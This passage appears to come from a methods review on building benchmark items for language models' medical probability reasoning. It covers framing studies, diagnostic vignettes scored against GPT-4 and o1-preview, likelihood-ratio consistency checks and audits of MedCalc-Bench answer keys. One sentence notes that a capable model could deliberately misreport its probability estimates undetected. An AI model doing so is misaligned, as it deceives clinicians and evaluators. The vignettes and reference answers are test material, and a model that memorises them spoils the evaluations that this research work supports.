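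Ten models answered the 75 questions, either directly from the raw data or by writing code to analyse it. The best, o4-mini, averaged 40.7% of the points directly and 43.0% with code. Its direct score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest, so it could often carry out a correction that it did not think of making. Code raised its score on confounding from 41% to 62%, so part of the failure was in handling hundreds of rows of data. An item with a small table like the one above would isolate the reasoning better.

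Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of three statistics doctoral students by an average of 11% of the maximum. That difference is too small to explain such low scores, but the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Du and colleagues also changed a drink's name while keeping the data the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated it beneficial as "HealthPlus" and harmful as "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. An item about a real drug therefore needs a copy with an invented name, because a model can answer the original from the drug's reputation.

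Questions on research articles are less closely related to the calculations here, but they include some of the same errors. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from 500 articles on tropical diseases. The questions include 475 on stated facts, 478 that require several steps of inference, and 479 that ask for the article's conclusion with its discussion section removed. Other models checked the options, and people reviewed doubtful cases. A reply counted as an exact match only if it contained all the correct options and no others.

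The best exact-match scores among 15 models were 93.5% on facts, 86.8% on inference and 81.2% on conclusions. Models chose options that used the wrong metric 9.4% of the time in the fact questions, options with a causal or logical error 17.7% of the time in the inference questions, and options that reversed cause and effect 12.6% of the time in the conclusion questions. These rates can't be used to rank the errors by difficulty because they come from different question sets with different numbers of options.

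The overall scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of epidemiological reasoning. Mistral-7B scored highest on conclusions, beating a model from the same company more than ten times its size. Every inference and conclusion question has one correct option, but the prompt says there may be several or none. Mistral-7B seldom chose more than one, while GPT-4o mini often added wrong options to the right one. On the inference questions, GPT-5 mini did about as well without the article as with it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not separate epidemiological reasoning from general scientific reading.

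Arithmetic was once the main obstacle for language models. *Efficacy and limitations of ChatGPT as a biostatistical problem-solving tool* (Ignjatović and Stevanović, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten problems from a handbook of medical statistics. GPT-3.5 solved five at the first attempt and GPT-4 solved six. Within three attempts, GPT-3.5 had solved seven and GPT-4 all ten, but the later attempts included hints and, in some cases, the correct answer. GPT-3.5 needed three attempts to calculate a confidence interval that GPT-4 got right the first time.

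### Whether the wording changes the advice

Patients and health professionals tend to rate a treatment more favourably when they read its relative risk reduction rather than its absolute risk reduction. No published study appears to have tested directly whether a language model's treatment advice shifts in the same way. The little evidence available comes from a related effect, gain-loss framing, in which the wording stresses either the good outcome or the bad one.

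*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios, a quarter of them about healthcare. Each scenario stated the same probability positively and negatively, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of the pairs, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain under the positive wording to no under the negative one. In a smaller test, putting the probability into one standard form cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%.

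Other results vary by model. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, compares GPT-4's 63-point swing on lung cancer surgery in Wang and Redelmeier's study with a 34-point swing among doctors in earlier research. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no such effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read up to four cards of extra information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Two of the six still had gaps of 28 to 66 points between the wordings. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked models positively and negatively worded questions about treatments. The rate of agreement on the evidence was 71.5% with framed questions and 76.1% at baseline, so most of the disagreement was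 present without the framing.

There is better evidence that chatbots fail to offer absolute numbers unprompted. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) asked three 2024 chatbots about breast and prostate cancer screening, with prompts ranging from a vague request for "the advantage" to a request for an absolute effect. Better-informed prompts produced much better answers, but even with those prompts ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the possible points for evidence-based information. When 300 members of the public wrote their own prompts, those without guidance got answers that scored 13% to 17% of the maximum.

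A direct test of relative against absolute wording would be easy to build, as long as both versions contain the same information. "The drug cuts the risk by 25%" leaves out the baseline that "the drug cuts the risk from 0.4% to 0.3%" includes, so a careful model should answer them differently. A fair pair gives the baseline in both: "Without the drug the risk is 0.4%, and the drug lowers it by a quarter" and "Without the drug the risk is 0.4%, and with it 0.3%". The designer would ask for a recommendation many times in each wording, to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation, and repeat the pair at a baseline of 40%. A model that recommends the drug equally often at both baselines isn't taking the size of the benefit into account, even if its answers are consistent across the two wordings.

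## Vignette items: estimating probabilities before and after a test

A vignette item describes a patient but doesn't give the numbers that a calculation item would, so a wrong answer can come from the estimate before the test, the update after it, or both. Researchers have given the best-studied set, which has only five cases, to practitioners, GPT-4 and o1-preview.

### Five cases and 553 practitioners

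Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed primary care staff in seven American states and Washington, DC, in 2018 and 2019. Of the 723 people invited, 553 answered every question on a paper form, without looking anything up. They were 290 residents (doctors still in training), 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Four of the cases describe a patient:

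- **Pneumonia.** A 35-year-old smoker has had five days of fatigue, productive cough, worsening breathlessness and fever, and her breath sounds are faint at the lower right. The test is a chest X-ray.
- **Breast cancer.** A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or specific risk factors comes for an annual visit. The test is a mammogram.
- **Cardiac ischemia** (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). A 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. The test is an exercise stress test.
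- **Urinary tract infection.** A 65-year-old man who came about his osteoarthritis has noticed foul-smelling urine but has no pain or difficulty urinating. The test is a urine culture.

For each patient, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The fifth case, which has no patient, is the Harvard question with the missing sensitivity filled in as 100%, so 2% is the only correct answer.

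The team set the reference ranges after finalising the survey. For each case, it first searched recent systematic reviews and meta-analyses for the pre-test probability and the test's sensitivity and specificity. It added important newer studies if the reviews were old, and took weighted averages of studies that guidelines commonly cite if there were no reviews. A panel of physicians then questioned the evidence and agreed on the answers.

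Bayes' rule links the ranges. For the stress test, the evidence gives a pre-test probability of 1% to 4.4% and an LR+ of 2.03 to 2.65. Combining the two low figures gives a post-test probability of 2%, and combining the two high figures gives 11%, matching the published range.

The practitioners' median estimate was above the reference range for all four patients at all three points. These estimates affected their treatment decisions. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat the woman with chest pain for ischemia, although the evidence puts her chance of having it at 11% or less. Physicians outside the United States also overestimate. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who gave estimates above the evidence in all six scenarios they saw.

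The urinary case is the weakest of the five. The man has no urinary symptoms, so the answer key assumes he has at most asymptomatic bacteriuria, meaning bacteria in the urine without an infection. His reference probability is therefore at most 8.3%, even after a positive culture. An item like this needs to define the disease. Morgan and colleagues point out that the definition has changed over time, and someone who answers 90% may be estimating the chance that he has bacteria in his urine.

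### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same cases

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave the five cases to GPT-4 with a prompt that made it answer with specific numbers. They ran the prompt 100 times for each case. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with o1-preview. The table shows median answers in percent.

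| Case | Point in time | Published evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| | After a positive result | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 94.9 |
| | After a negative result | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Breast cancer | Before the test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| | After a positive result | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
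| | After a negative result | Below 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cardiac ischemia | Before the test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| | After a positive result | 2–11 | 70 | 68.7 | 10.9 |
| | After a negative result | 0.4–2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Urinary tract infection | Before the test | 0–1 | 20 | 25.6 | 15 |
| | After a positive result | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| | After a negative result | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

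On the fifth case, GPT-4's median estimate was the correct 2%, with almost no variation between runs, while the practitioners' median was 95%. That question included every number needed for the calculation and is famous enough that the model may have memorized the answer. For the four patients, only two of GPT-4's 12 median estimates fell within the reference ranges.

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners on every estimate before a test and after a negative result. After positive results, it was more accurate on breast cancer and the fifth case, about the same on pneumonia and ischemia, and less accurate on the urinary case. Part of its advantage comes from consistency. For the man with foul-smelling urine, its median estimate before the test (26%) was further from the evidence than the practitioners' (20%), yet its average error was smaller, at 26 percentage points against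 32, because some practitioners gave very high answers. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people, so a narrow spread is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy.

The o1-preview results resemble GPT-4's except on the stress test, where o1-preview's median after a positive result was 10.9%, just inside the reference range. The o1-preview results do not support the word "superhuman" in the preprint's title. After a positive urine culture, o1-preview's average error was 78 percentage points, compared with 62 for the practitioners. After a positive X-ray, their average errors were almost equal.

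The journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), dropped the word "superhuman" from its title and describes o1-preview as modestly better than GPT-4 overall on these cases. It also calls the 553 practitioners nationally representative, which is generous because they came from seven states and the capital, and more than half were residents. Newer models have replaced o1-preview, and Brodeur and colleagues expect them to do at least as well.

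### Checking two answers against each other

GPT-4's 69% for ischemia after a positive stress test is far above the evidence, and its 3% before the test is within it. The error must therefore be in the update. Its size comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. Dividing the post-test odds by the pre-test odds gives the likelihood ratio that the model must have applied, whether or not it thought of one:

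- 3% is odds of 3 / 97 = 0.031
- 69% is odds of 69 / 31 = 2.23
- Implied LR+ = 2.23 / 0.031 = 72

The reference ranges imply an LR+ between 2 and 3. An LR+ of 72 would require a false positive rate below 1.4% even if the stress test detected every case of ischemia.

This check requires only the test's published accuracy, which is much easier to find than this woman's true probability of ischemia. A positive stress test should multiply the odds by the same amount whether someone initially puts her chance at 10% or 30%.

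Morgan and colleagues used the same method for the practitioners and called the result an "imputed" likelihood ratio. They calculated a ratio for each person and took the median. For the two models, only the median probabilities are available, so the ratios in the last two columns are the odds at the median post-test probability divided by the odds at the median pre-test probability. The third column gives the same calculation for the practitioners, to show how much this shortcut changes the result.

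| Test | Published LR+ | Practitioners, from the medians | Practitioners, median of individual ratios | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Mammogram | 13–33 | 19 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Exercise stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Urine culture | 9 | 16 | 9 | 26 | 51 |

The two methods agree for the X-ray and the stress test but differ by a factor of about two for the other tests, so a ratio calculated from medians is only a rough guide. Rounding the medians also changes the ratio, for example from 86 to 72 for GPT-4 on the stress test, where the unrounded medians are 2.5% and 68.7%.

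Neither problem changes the conclusion about the stress test. The middle half of GPT-4's answers ran from 2% to 5% before the test and from 65% to 70% after a positive result. The lowest LR+ these ranges allow, from 5% before and 65% after, is 35, more than ten times the published figure.

GPT-4's estimate of 7.8% after a positive mammogram is inside the reference range, but two errors behind it cancelled out. Its pre-test estimate of 1.4% was almost five times the top of the reference range, and its implied LR+ of 6 was less than half the lowest published value. If GPT-4 had started from 1.4% and applied the published ratios, it would have answered between 16% and 32%. A scorer who saw only the post-test probability would have marked it correct and missed both errors. GPT-4 may also have repeated the 7.8% from the textbook mammography problem, where it is the exact answer.

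Some errors are visible without any published figures. The probability before a test has to lie between the probabilities after a positive and after a negative result, because it is their weighted average:

pre-test probability = share testing positive × probability after a positive result + share testing negative × probability after a negative result

GPT-4's median estimates for ischemia break this rule. They were 2.5% before the stress test, 68.7% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Both results raised the estimate, which is inconsistent whatever share of tests is positive.

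At least half of the runs gave 2.5% or less before the test, and at least three quarters gave 3% or more after a negative result. If each run answered all three questions, at least 25 of the 100 must have raised the probability after a negative result, so the increase is not just a side effect of using medians.

Many practitioners made a similar mistake with the mammogram. Their median likelihood ratio for a negative result was 1.0, so at least half of them did not lower their estimate of the chance of cancer after a negative mammogram. Yet after a positive one, they typically multiplied the odds by 44. These estimates are inconsistent, because if a positive result raises the odds of cancer, a negative result must lower them.

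The o1-preview figures for the stress test are consistent with each other. With 5% before the test, 10.9% after a positive result and 2% after a negative one, about a third of such women would have to test positive. A designer could add a fourth question asking the model for that share and check whether the answer is close to a third.

A model can pass this check and still be wrong about the patient. If it put this woman's chance of ischemia at 50% before the test and 72% afterwards, its LR+ would be a reasonable 2.6, but its pre-test estimate would be more than ten times too high. The check is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where small changes in the answer change the odds a lot. From a pre-test probability of 72%, a post-test answer of 95% implies a likelihood ratio of 7, and an answer of 98% implies 19.

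The word "positive" is also ambiguous. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced each test to two results, although a clearly abnormal stress test is stronger evidence than a borderline one. GPT-4 may have treated "positive" as clearly abnormal, which would justify a higher ratio than 2.65, though hardly one of 72. A better item would describe how abnormal the result was.

### Ways to get a probability out of a model

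Rodman and colleagues asked for a number. A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. If the prompt ends with "Does the patient have sepsis? A. Yes. B. No", the researcher can read off the probability that the model gives to "A". A third method is to sample repeatedly, either by asking for a number many times and taking the median, or by asking for a yes or no many times and calculating the share of yes replies.

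*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two methods on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts to decide who had sepsis (43% of the patients), an arrhythmia (16%) or congestive heart failure (11%), so the answer key came from real patients' diagnoses rather than published averages. Gao and colleagues turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard program that learns from past cases by combining many small decision trees, on the same data.

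The AUROC measures how well each method ranked the patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. Token probabilities averaged 49.9% and stated numbers 50.9%, so neither method could tell patients with the disease from those without it.

The token probabilities all lay between 32.3% and 33.7%, regardless of the patient. Yet on sepsis their calibration error was 0.07 for both models, lower than the trained program's 0.09. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of patients who turned out to have the disease. Answering about 33% for every patient happens to be fairly close to the sepsis prevalence of 43%, so good calibration on one disease can hide a complete inability to distinguish patients.

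The probabilities the models stated for heart failure were badly off, with a calibration error of 0.59 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the text, Llama's error fell to 0.01. Sex cannot change the risk of heart failure that much, so Llama's estimates must have depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

The evidence in Gao and colleagues' study is too narrow to support their general conclusion that language models cannot provide reliable pre-test probabilities. Both models they tested were well behind the best ones when the study appeared. The inputs included neither a heart rate nor an electrocardiogram, so a cardiologist would also have struggled to spot an arrhythmia. The trained program could also learn how common each condition was from other patients in the same group, while the language models had to guess. XGBoost came close to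 matching the version trained on the raw data when it was given the models' internal representations of the text, which suggests that the models had extracted something useful from the records.

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities were better than stated ones at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly every comparison. It tested six large open models on four sets of medical questions and on records of patients' social circumstances, such as employment and smoking, with two possible answers to each question. The stated probabilities were mostly multiples of ten, and some models chose an answer and then gave it a probability below 50%.

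The two studies measured different things. Gu and colleagues measured how confident a model is that its answer is correct, on questions that the models mostly got right. A pre-test probability is the chance that the patient has the disease, before the test result is known. Suppose a model has good reason to think that 60% of patients like this one have sepsis. If asked whether this patient has sepsis, yes or no, it should answer "yes" every time. The token probability of "yes" and the share of "yes" replies in repeated sampling should then both be close to 100%, so neither method would recover the 60%.

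Token probabilities also have practical drawbacks. As of 2024, the companies behind Gemini and Claude did not give users access to them, and they are hard to extract when a model writes out its working first, because the answer then has no fixed position. The most practical method for a vignette item is to ask for a number in several fresh conversations and keep every reply. The median gives the estimate, the spread shows how stable it is, and the designer can calculate a likelihood ratio for each run.

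### Whether the numbers fit together and match decisions

A stated probability is useful to a doctor only if it reflects what the model has inferred from the case. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested this on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at minimal and at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller open model, Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave the probability of the disease in one conversation and, in another about the same patient, chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

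Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model used, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the 60 do, the model's diagnoses contain information that its estimates did not reflect.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained some information about who was ill that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance.

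The models were better at changing their decisions in the right direction. Their decisions should have shifted steadily towards diagnosing the disease as the stated probability rose, and they clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results in six more were consistent with a steady shift but did not establish one, and only Llama's results on the fever task went against it. In a further check, the prompt told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest estimates. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers no more than between ordinary repeats, but Llama changed its answers considerably.

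The same study applied the weighted-average rule that GPT-4 broke on the stress test. Each model estimated the probability of disease without knowing a certain fact about the patient, the probability given each possible value of that fact, and how likely each value was. The errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the patient data, and no model was consistently the best. A model whose decisions matched its probabilities well did not necessarily do well here, so a designer who cares about both has to test both.

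Passing the tests on decisions proves less than failing them, because it shows only that the model behaves like some sensible decision-maker who believes the stated numbers. Those numbers can still be wrong, and a sufficiently capable model could deliberately misreport its estimates without being detected.

It also matters whether the pre-test and post-test questions are asked in the same conversation. In the surgery experiment by Vitali and Banaji, each model could see its earlier answers, and the order of the questions had an effect size of 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.54 for GPT-4o, against 0.33 for human participants. If a model gives both probabilities in one conversation, the second may be consistent with the first only because the first is still in view. Using separate conversations tests whether the model's estimates are stable, while a single conversation is closer to how a doctor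 would use the model. Morgan and colleagues faced a similar problem with people, since their form required a pre-test estimate first, which may not be how practitioners normally think.

A model may estimate probabilities well even if it fails to combine them correctly. In one experiment in *MoBayes*, a leading model from either the GPT-5.4 or the Gemini 3.1 family listed the features of 18 diseases and estimated how common each feature was in each disease. An ordinary program stored these estimates in a table, chose which questions to ask simulated patients and applied Bayes' rule to their replies. The model and program together diagnosed the patients better than the same model did when it ran the whole consultation itself, although the model supplied all the medical knowledge in both cases.

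A designer can make the same comparison with a single vignette. For the woman with chest pain, the designer would ask the model to estimate her pre-test probability in one conversation and the sensitivity and specificity of the stress test in another, then calculate the post-test probability from those estimates and compare it with the model's direct answer. If the calculated probability falls within 2% to 11% and the direct answer is 69%, the model could supply the figures needed for a correct answer but did not use them when asked directly.

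## Establishing the correct answer: lessons from MedCalc-Bench

Producing the reference range for the woman with chest pain took a literature search and a panel of physicians, while calculating the PPV in a calculation item takes one line of arithmetic. Most reference answers come from one of four sources, each prone to a different kind of error.

| Source | Example | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
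| A formula | The PPV, from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence | An outdated version, a bug in the program, or an input that the question leaves out |
| One study | The likelihood ratio of 20.4 for heavy smoking | A small or unusual sample, and other studies with other figures |
| A pooled review | The average sensitivity of a stress test | An average that fits none of the clinics behind it |
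| Expert consensus | What counts as a urinary tract infection | Experts disagree, and guidelines change |

Suppose one study of a test finds a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while another finds 80% and 90%. The LR+ is 18 in the first study and 8 in the second. If a patient has a 10% chance of disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 67% using the first study or 47% using the second. EBMQA settles such conflicts by taking the midpoint, here 57%, which neither study supports. Averaging the sensitivities and specificities gives 56%, which neither study supports either. The designer can either name the study that the model should use or accept any answer from 47% to 67%.

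Errors also arise when a language model copies the inputs from a text. MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions about clinical calculators, is the best-documented case because three later groups checked its answers.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

A clinical calculator is a formula or a points table that turns facts about a patient into a number, such as an estimate of kidney function. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEDCALC-BENCH*, chose 55 calculators that the website MDCalc lists as popular with clinicians. Of these, 36 are equations and 19 add up points. One is Wells' score for suspected blood clots. Each of the 1,047 test items has a patient note, a question, an answer and a worked explanation. The team produced most of them in four steps:

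1. GPT-3.5 searched a collection of more than 180,000 public patient notes, most of them from published case reports, for patients to whom each calculator applied.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needed. The team kept a note if it had every required number and at least half of all the required findings.
3. Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values.
4. Scripts, one for each calculator, applied the formula and wrote the explanation.

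For 21 calculators without suitable notes, programs or clinicians wrote the notes instead.

The supplement prints a sample of the screening in step 1, for a young man with jaundice. The output lists his bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. The true value in the note is 7.93 mg/dL. The output also lists a systolic blood pressure of 110, but the note never mentions blood pressure, and 110 was his pulse. People checked the extracted values later, so these mistakes may never have reached an answer, but that check would have missed a wrong formula in step 4.

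### What the audits found

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 of 1,048 items after two clinicians reviewed the doubtful ones. Some errors affected every item for a calculator. The formula for a baby's due date had a typo. The Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, added a point for every woman instead of only for pregnancy and certain obstetric conditions. A question about the heart's electrical timing required an answer in seconds, but the key was in milliseconds. More than 40 items with negative answers had their upper and lower limits swapped, so the scoring program rejected every reply, including the correct one.

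Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the code for all 55 calculators in March 2026 and reported over 20 errors, though the published table adds up to 20. The misspelling "liver_diease" meant that no patient received points for liver disease in an index of chronic illness. Two swapped digits in a molecular weight made a unit conversion for bilirubin wrong. At least one entry is less clearly an error. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na, a score for severe liver disease, with the newer MELD 3.0, but the old formula still gives the correct answer to a question that asks for MELD-Na by name.

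The two audits found different faults in APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care. Wang and colleagues found a wrong threshold for a measure of oxygen exchange, and Krohn-Grimberghe found mismatched variable names that dropped the points for chronic illness. The mismatch affected ten answers even in the "Verified" edition, which the benchmark's makers had released as a correction, so one careful review can evidently miss errors.

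The largest audit is by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, which they revised in 2026. It had three phases, designed to save physicians' time for the items most likely to be wrong:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search engine, checked each published answer against the note, the extracted values and the scoring rule. Five copies worked separately, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four rejected it. They rejected 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%), spread over 40 calculators. A physician who read seven of the critiques agreed with all seven.
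2. Other copies of the model saw only the note and the question, and either calculated an answer with search and Python or replied that it could not be calculated. Five copies again worked on each item, and they reached sufficient agreement on 887 of them. On 220 of these, the new answer differed from the published one by more than 5%. On another 66, the new answer was that nothing could be calculated.
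3. Three physicians solved 50 of the 286 disputed items, one physician to an item, without seeing either answer. The recomputed answers agreed with theirs on 37 items (74%) and the published answers on 10 (20%).

The 286 disputed items are 27.3% of the test. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because the 160 items without agreement are probably the hardest. But physicians found that a fifth of the disputed published answers they checked were right, so the figure may be too high. If the same were true of all 286, about 229 published answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test, before counting any of the 160. The similar figure from phase 1 doesn't confirm the estimate, because the same model was used for both. No physician solved any of the 601 items on which the published and recomputed answers agreed, so errors common to both would have gone unnoticed. The safest reading is that more than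 a fifth of the answers were wrong.

One disputed item asks for the "albumin corrected anion gap" of a man with a dangerous complication of diabetes. The anion gap is the sodium in the blood minus the chloride and the bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The correction adds 2.5 for every unit that albumin, a blood protein, is below 4. The note gives no albumin level, but GPT-4 used his haemoglobin, 17.1, instead. The published answer is therefore 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, an impossible result for this patient. The correct reply is that the albumin level is missing. Another item applies a sodium correction for high blood sugar to a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL.

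Other items have several defensible answers. Many notes follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't specify a day. Krohn-Grimberghe gives the example of a man whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, was 1.0 at a clinic in July and 2.0 in an emergency department six days later. His estimated kidney function is 61 mL per minute with the earlier value and 30 with the later one. The answer can also depend on which guideline is used. Ye and colleagues give the example of converting methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine. The multiplier for daily doses above 60 mg was 12 in older US guidance and is 4.7 in the current guidance, so 70 mg a day converts to 840 mg or 329 mg. Some states still seem to follow the older rule.

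### What a faulty key does to scores and to training

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models of February 2026 on the 887 recomputed items, with access to search and code. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the published answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. The size of that gain is less certain than its direction, because a language model, Gemini, produced most of the corrected answers, and a model that interprets an ambiguous note as Gemini did gets credit for it. The physicians' answers avoid this problem but cover only 50 items.

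Scores also depend on the edition of the test. In a company announcement, Anthropic reported 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MedCalc-Bench without stating the edition. Ye and colleagues got 62.6% from the same model on the original edition and 80.5% on version 1.2. They estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items, so the 18-point gap reflects both better reference answers and different questions.

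Developers also train models on benchmarks, and a wrong answer key does more lasting damage there. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each reply that matches the key. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 items, one with the published answers and the other with the recomputed ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had solved. Late in training, the copy trained on recomputed answers averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

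Those 50 items were the most disputed, so they exaggerate the effect. The gap was about 9 points across all 887 items and about one point on three other sets of medical questions. The experiment used a single small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Closed book, open book or calculator

In a closed-book test, the model gets the note and the question and has to remember the formula. An open-book test adds the formula, and a calculator-allowed test lets the model run code or use a ready-made calculator. MedCalc-Bench was originally a closed-book test, and it remained difficult for models well after GPT-4. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on the 1,100-item edition without a calculator, and the average score was 44%.

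Krohn-Grimberghe argues that MedCalc-Bench scores mostly measure memory for formulas. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, scored 51.9% on the 1,100 items of the Verified edition with the usual prompt. It scored 81.5% when the prompt also included the calculator's formula, definitions and units. Adding instructions on how to choose the right visit and work through the steps raised the score only to 82.0%.

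The baseline score is unreliable because both models could run Python, although the prompt didn't ask them to, and they ran in different software. GLM-4.6V may have used code for some of its 51.9%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, scored 36.0% with the usual prompt and 85.5% with the formula on a sample of 275 items. The formula added about 30 points for GLM-4.6V and 50 for GLM-4.7. The benefit is clearly large, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of it comes from memory and how much from arithmetic.

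The estimated ceiling of 95% to 97% is weaker evidence. GLM-4.6V, given the formula and the instructions, got 902 of 1,100 items right. Krohn-Grimberghe gave only the other 198 to GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, and it solved 140, bringing the total to 1,042, or 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining 58 errors to the answer key or the scoring and 10 to ambiguity. Counting these 29 as correct gives 97.4%.

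GPT-5.2-Thinking was not tested on the 902 items that the weaker model had solved, and the estimate assumes that it would get them all right. If it missed 3% of them, the lower figure would drop to about 92%. The sorting of its 58 errors also relied partly on the model's own assessment. Krohn-Grimberghe did the project alone over four weekends, using language models to review the calculators, write the corrected code and draft the text. Anyone can confirm the spelling mistakes and wrong coefficients in the code, but the sorting of the last 58 errors needs a second reader.

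Wang and colleagues separated the formula from the arithmetic more cleanly and scored answers more strictly. GPT-4o mini solved about 31% of their cleaned items when it worked step by step unaided, and 65% when a program looked up the formula and ran the model's code. It scored 53% without code execution and 26% without the formula lookup, so running code did not help when the model had the wrong formula.

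Once a model may use calculators, choosing the right one becomes part of the test. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) gives the model a set of candidate calculators and questions that describe a goal without naming a calculator, and some of its tasks feed one calculator's result into another. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) scores the choice of calculator separately from whether the model completes the task, so a model still gets credit for a good choice if it makes a mistake later.

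Whether to supply reference material depends on the claim the score has to support. The formula for a PPV is short and appears in many textbooks, so supplying it would change little for a leading model. For a vignette item, the useful material is a page of published sensitivities and specificities for several tests and patient groups. If a model has this page and still gives the woman with chest pain a 69% chance of ischemia, it has chosen the wrong figures or failed to combine them. Running the item with and without the page shows how much of the error comes from recall.

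### A procedure for predictive-value and likelihood-ratio items

The faults in MedCalc-Bench suggest five checks for a designer:

1. Compute every answer in code, from the original counts and not from rounded percentages. A second person should write the program again from the source. Both programs should then pass cases with known answers: a likelihood ratio of 1 must leave the probability unchanged, and at a prevalence of 50% a test with equal sensitivity and specificity must have a PPV equal to both. The designer should also feed each reference answer to the scoring program as if it were a reply. That test would have exposed the reversed limits.
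2. State the source, its version and the range of defensible answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a model for this, because every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a particular version of its source.
3. Have at least two clinicians solve the items without seeing the key. Someone who has seen an answer is more likely to accept it. The clinicians should also solve a random sample of items that nobody disputes, which the audit by Ye and colleagues left out. Even if 50 such items turn out to be free of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Clinicians disagree too: the two medical experts in Wang and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on a model's final answer 96% of the time, but on its formula only 85% of the time.
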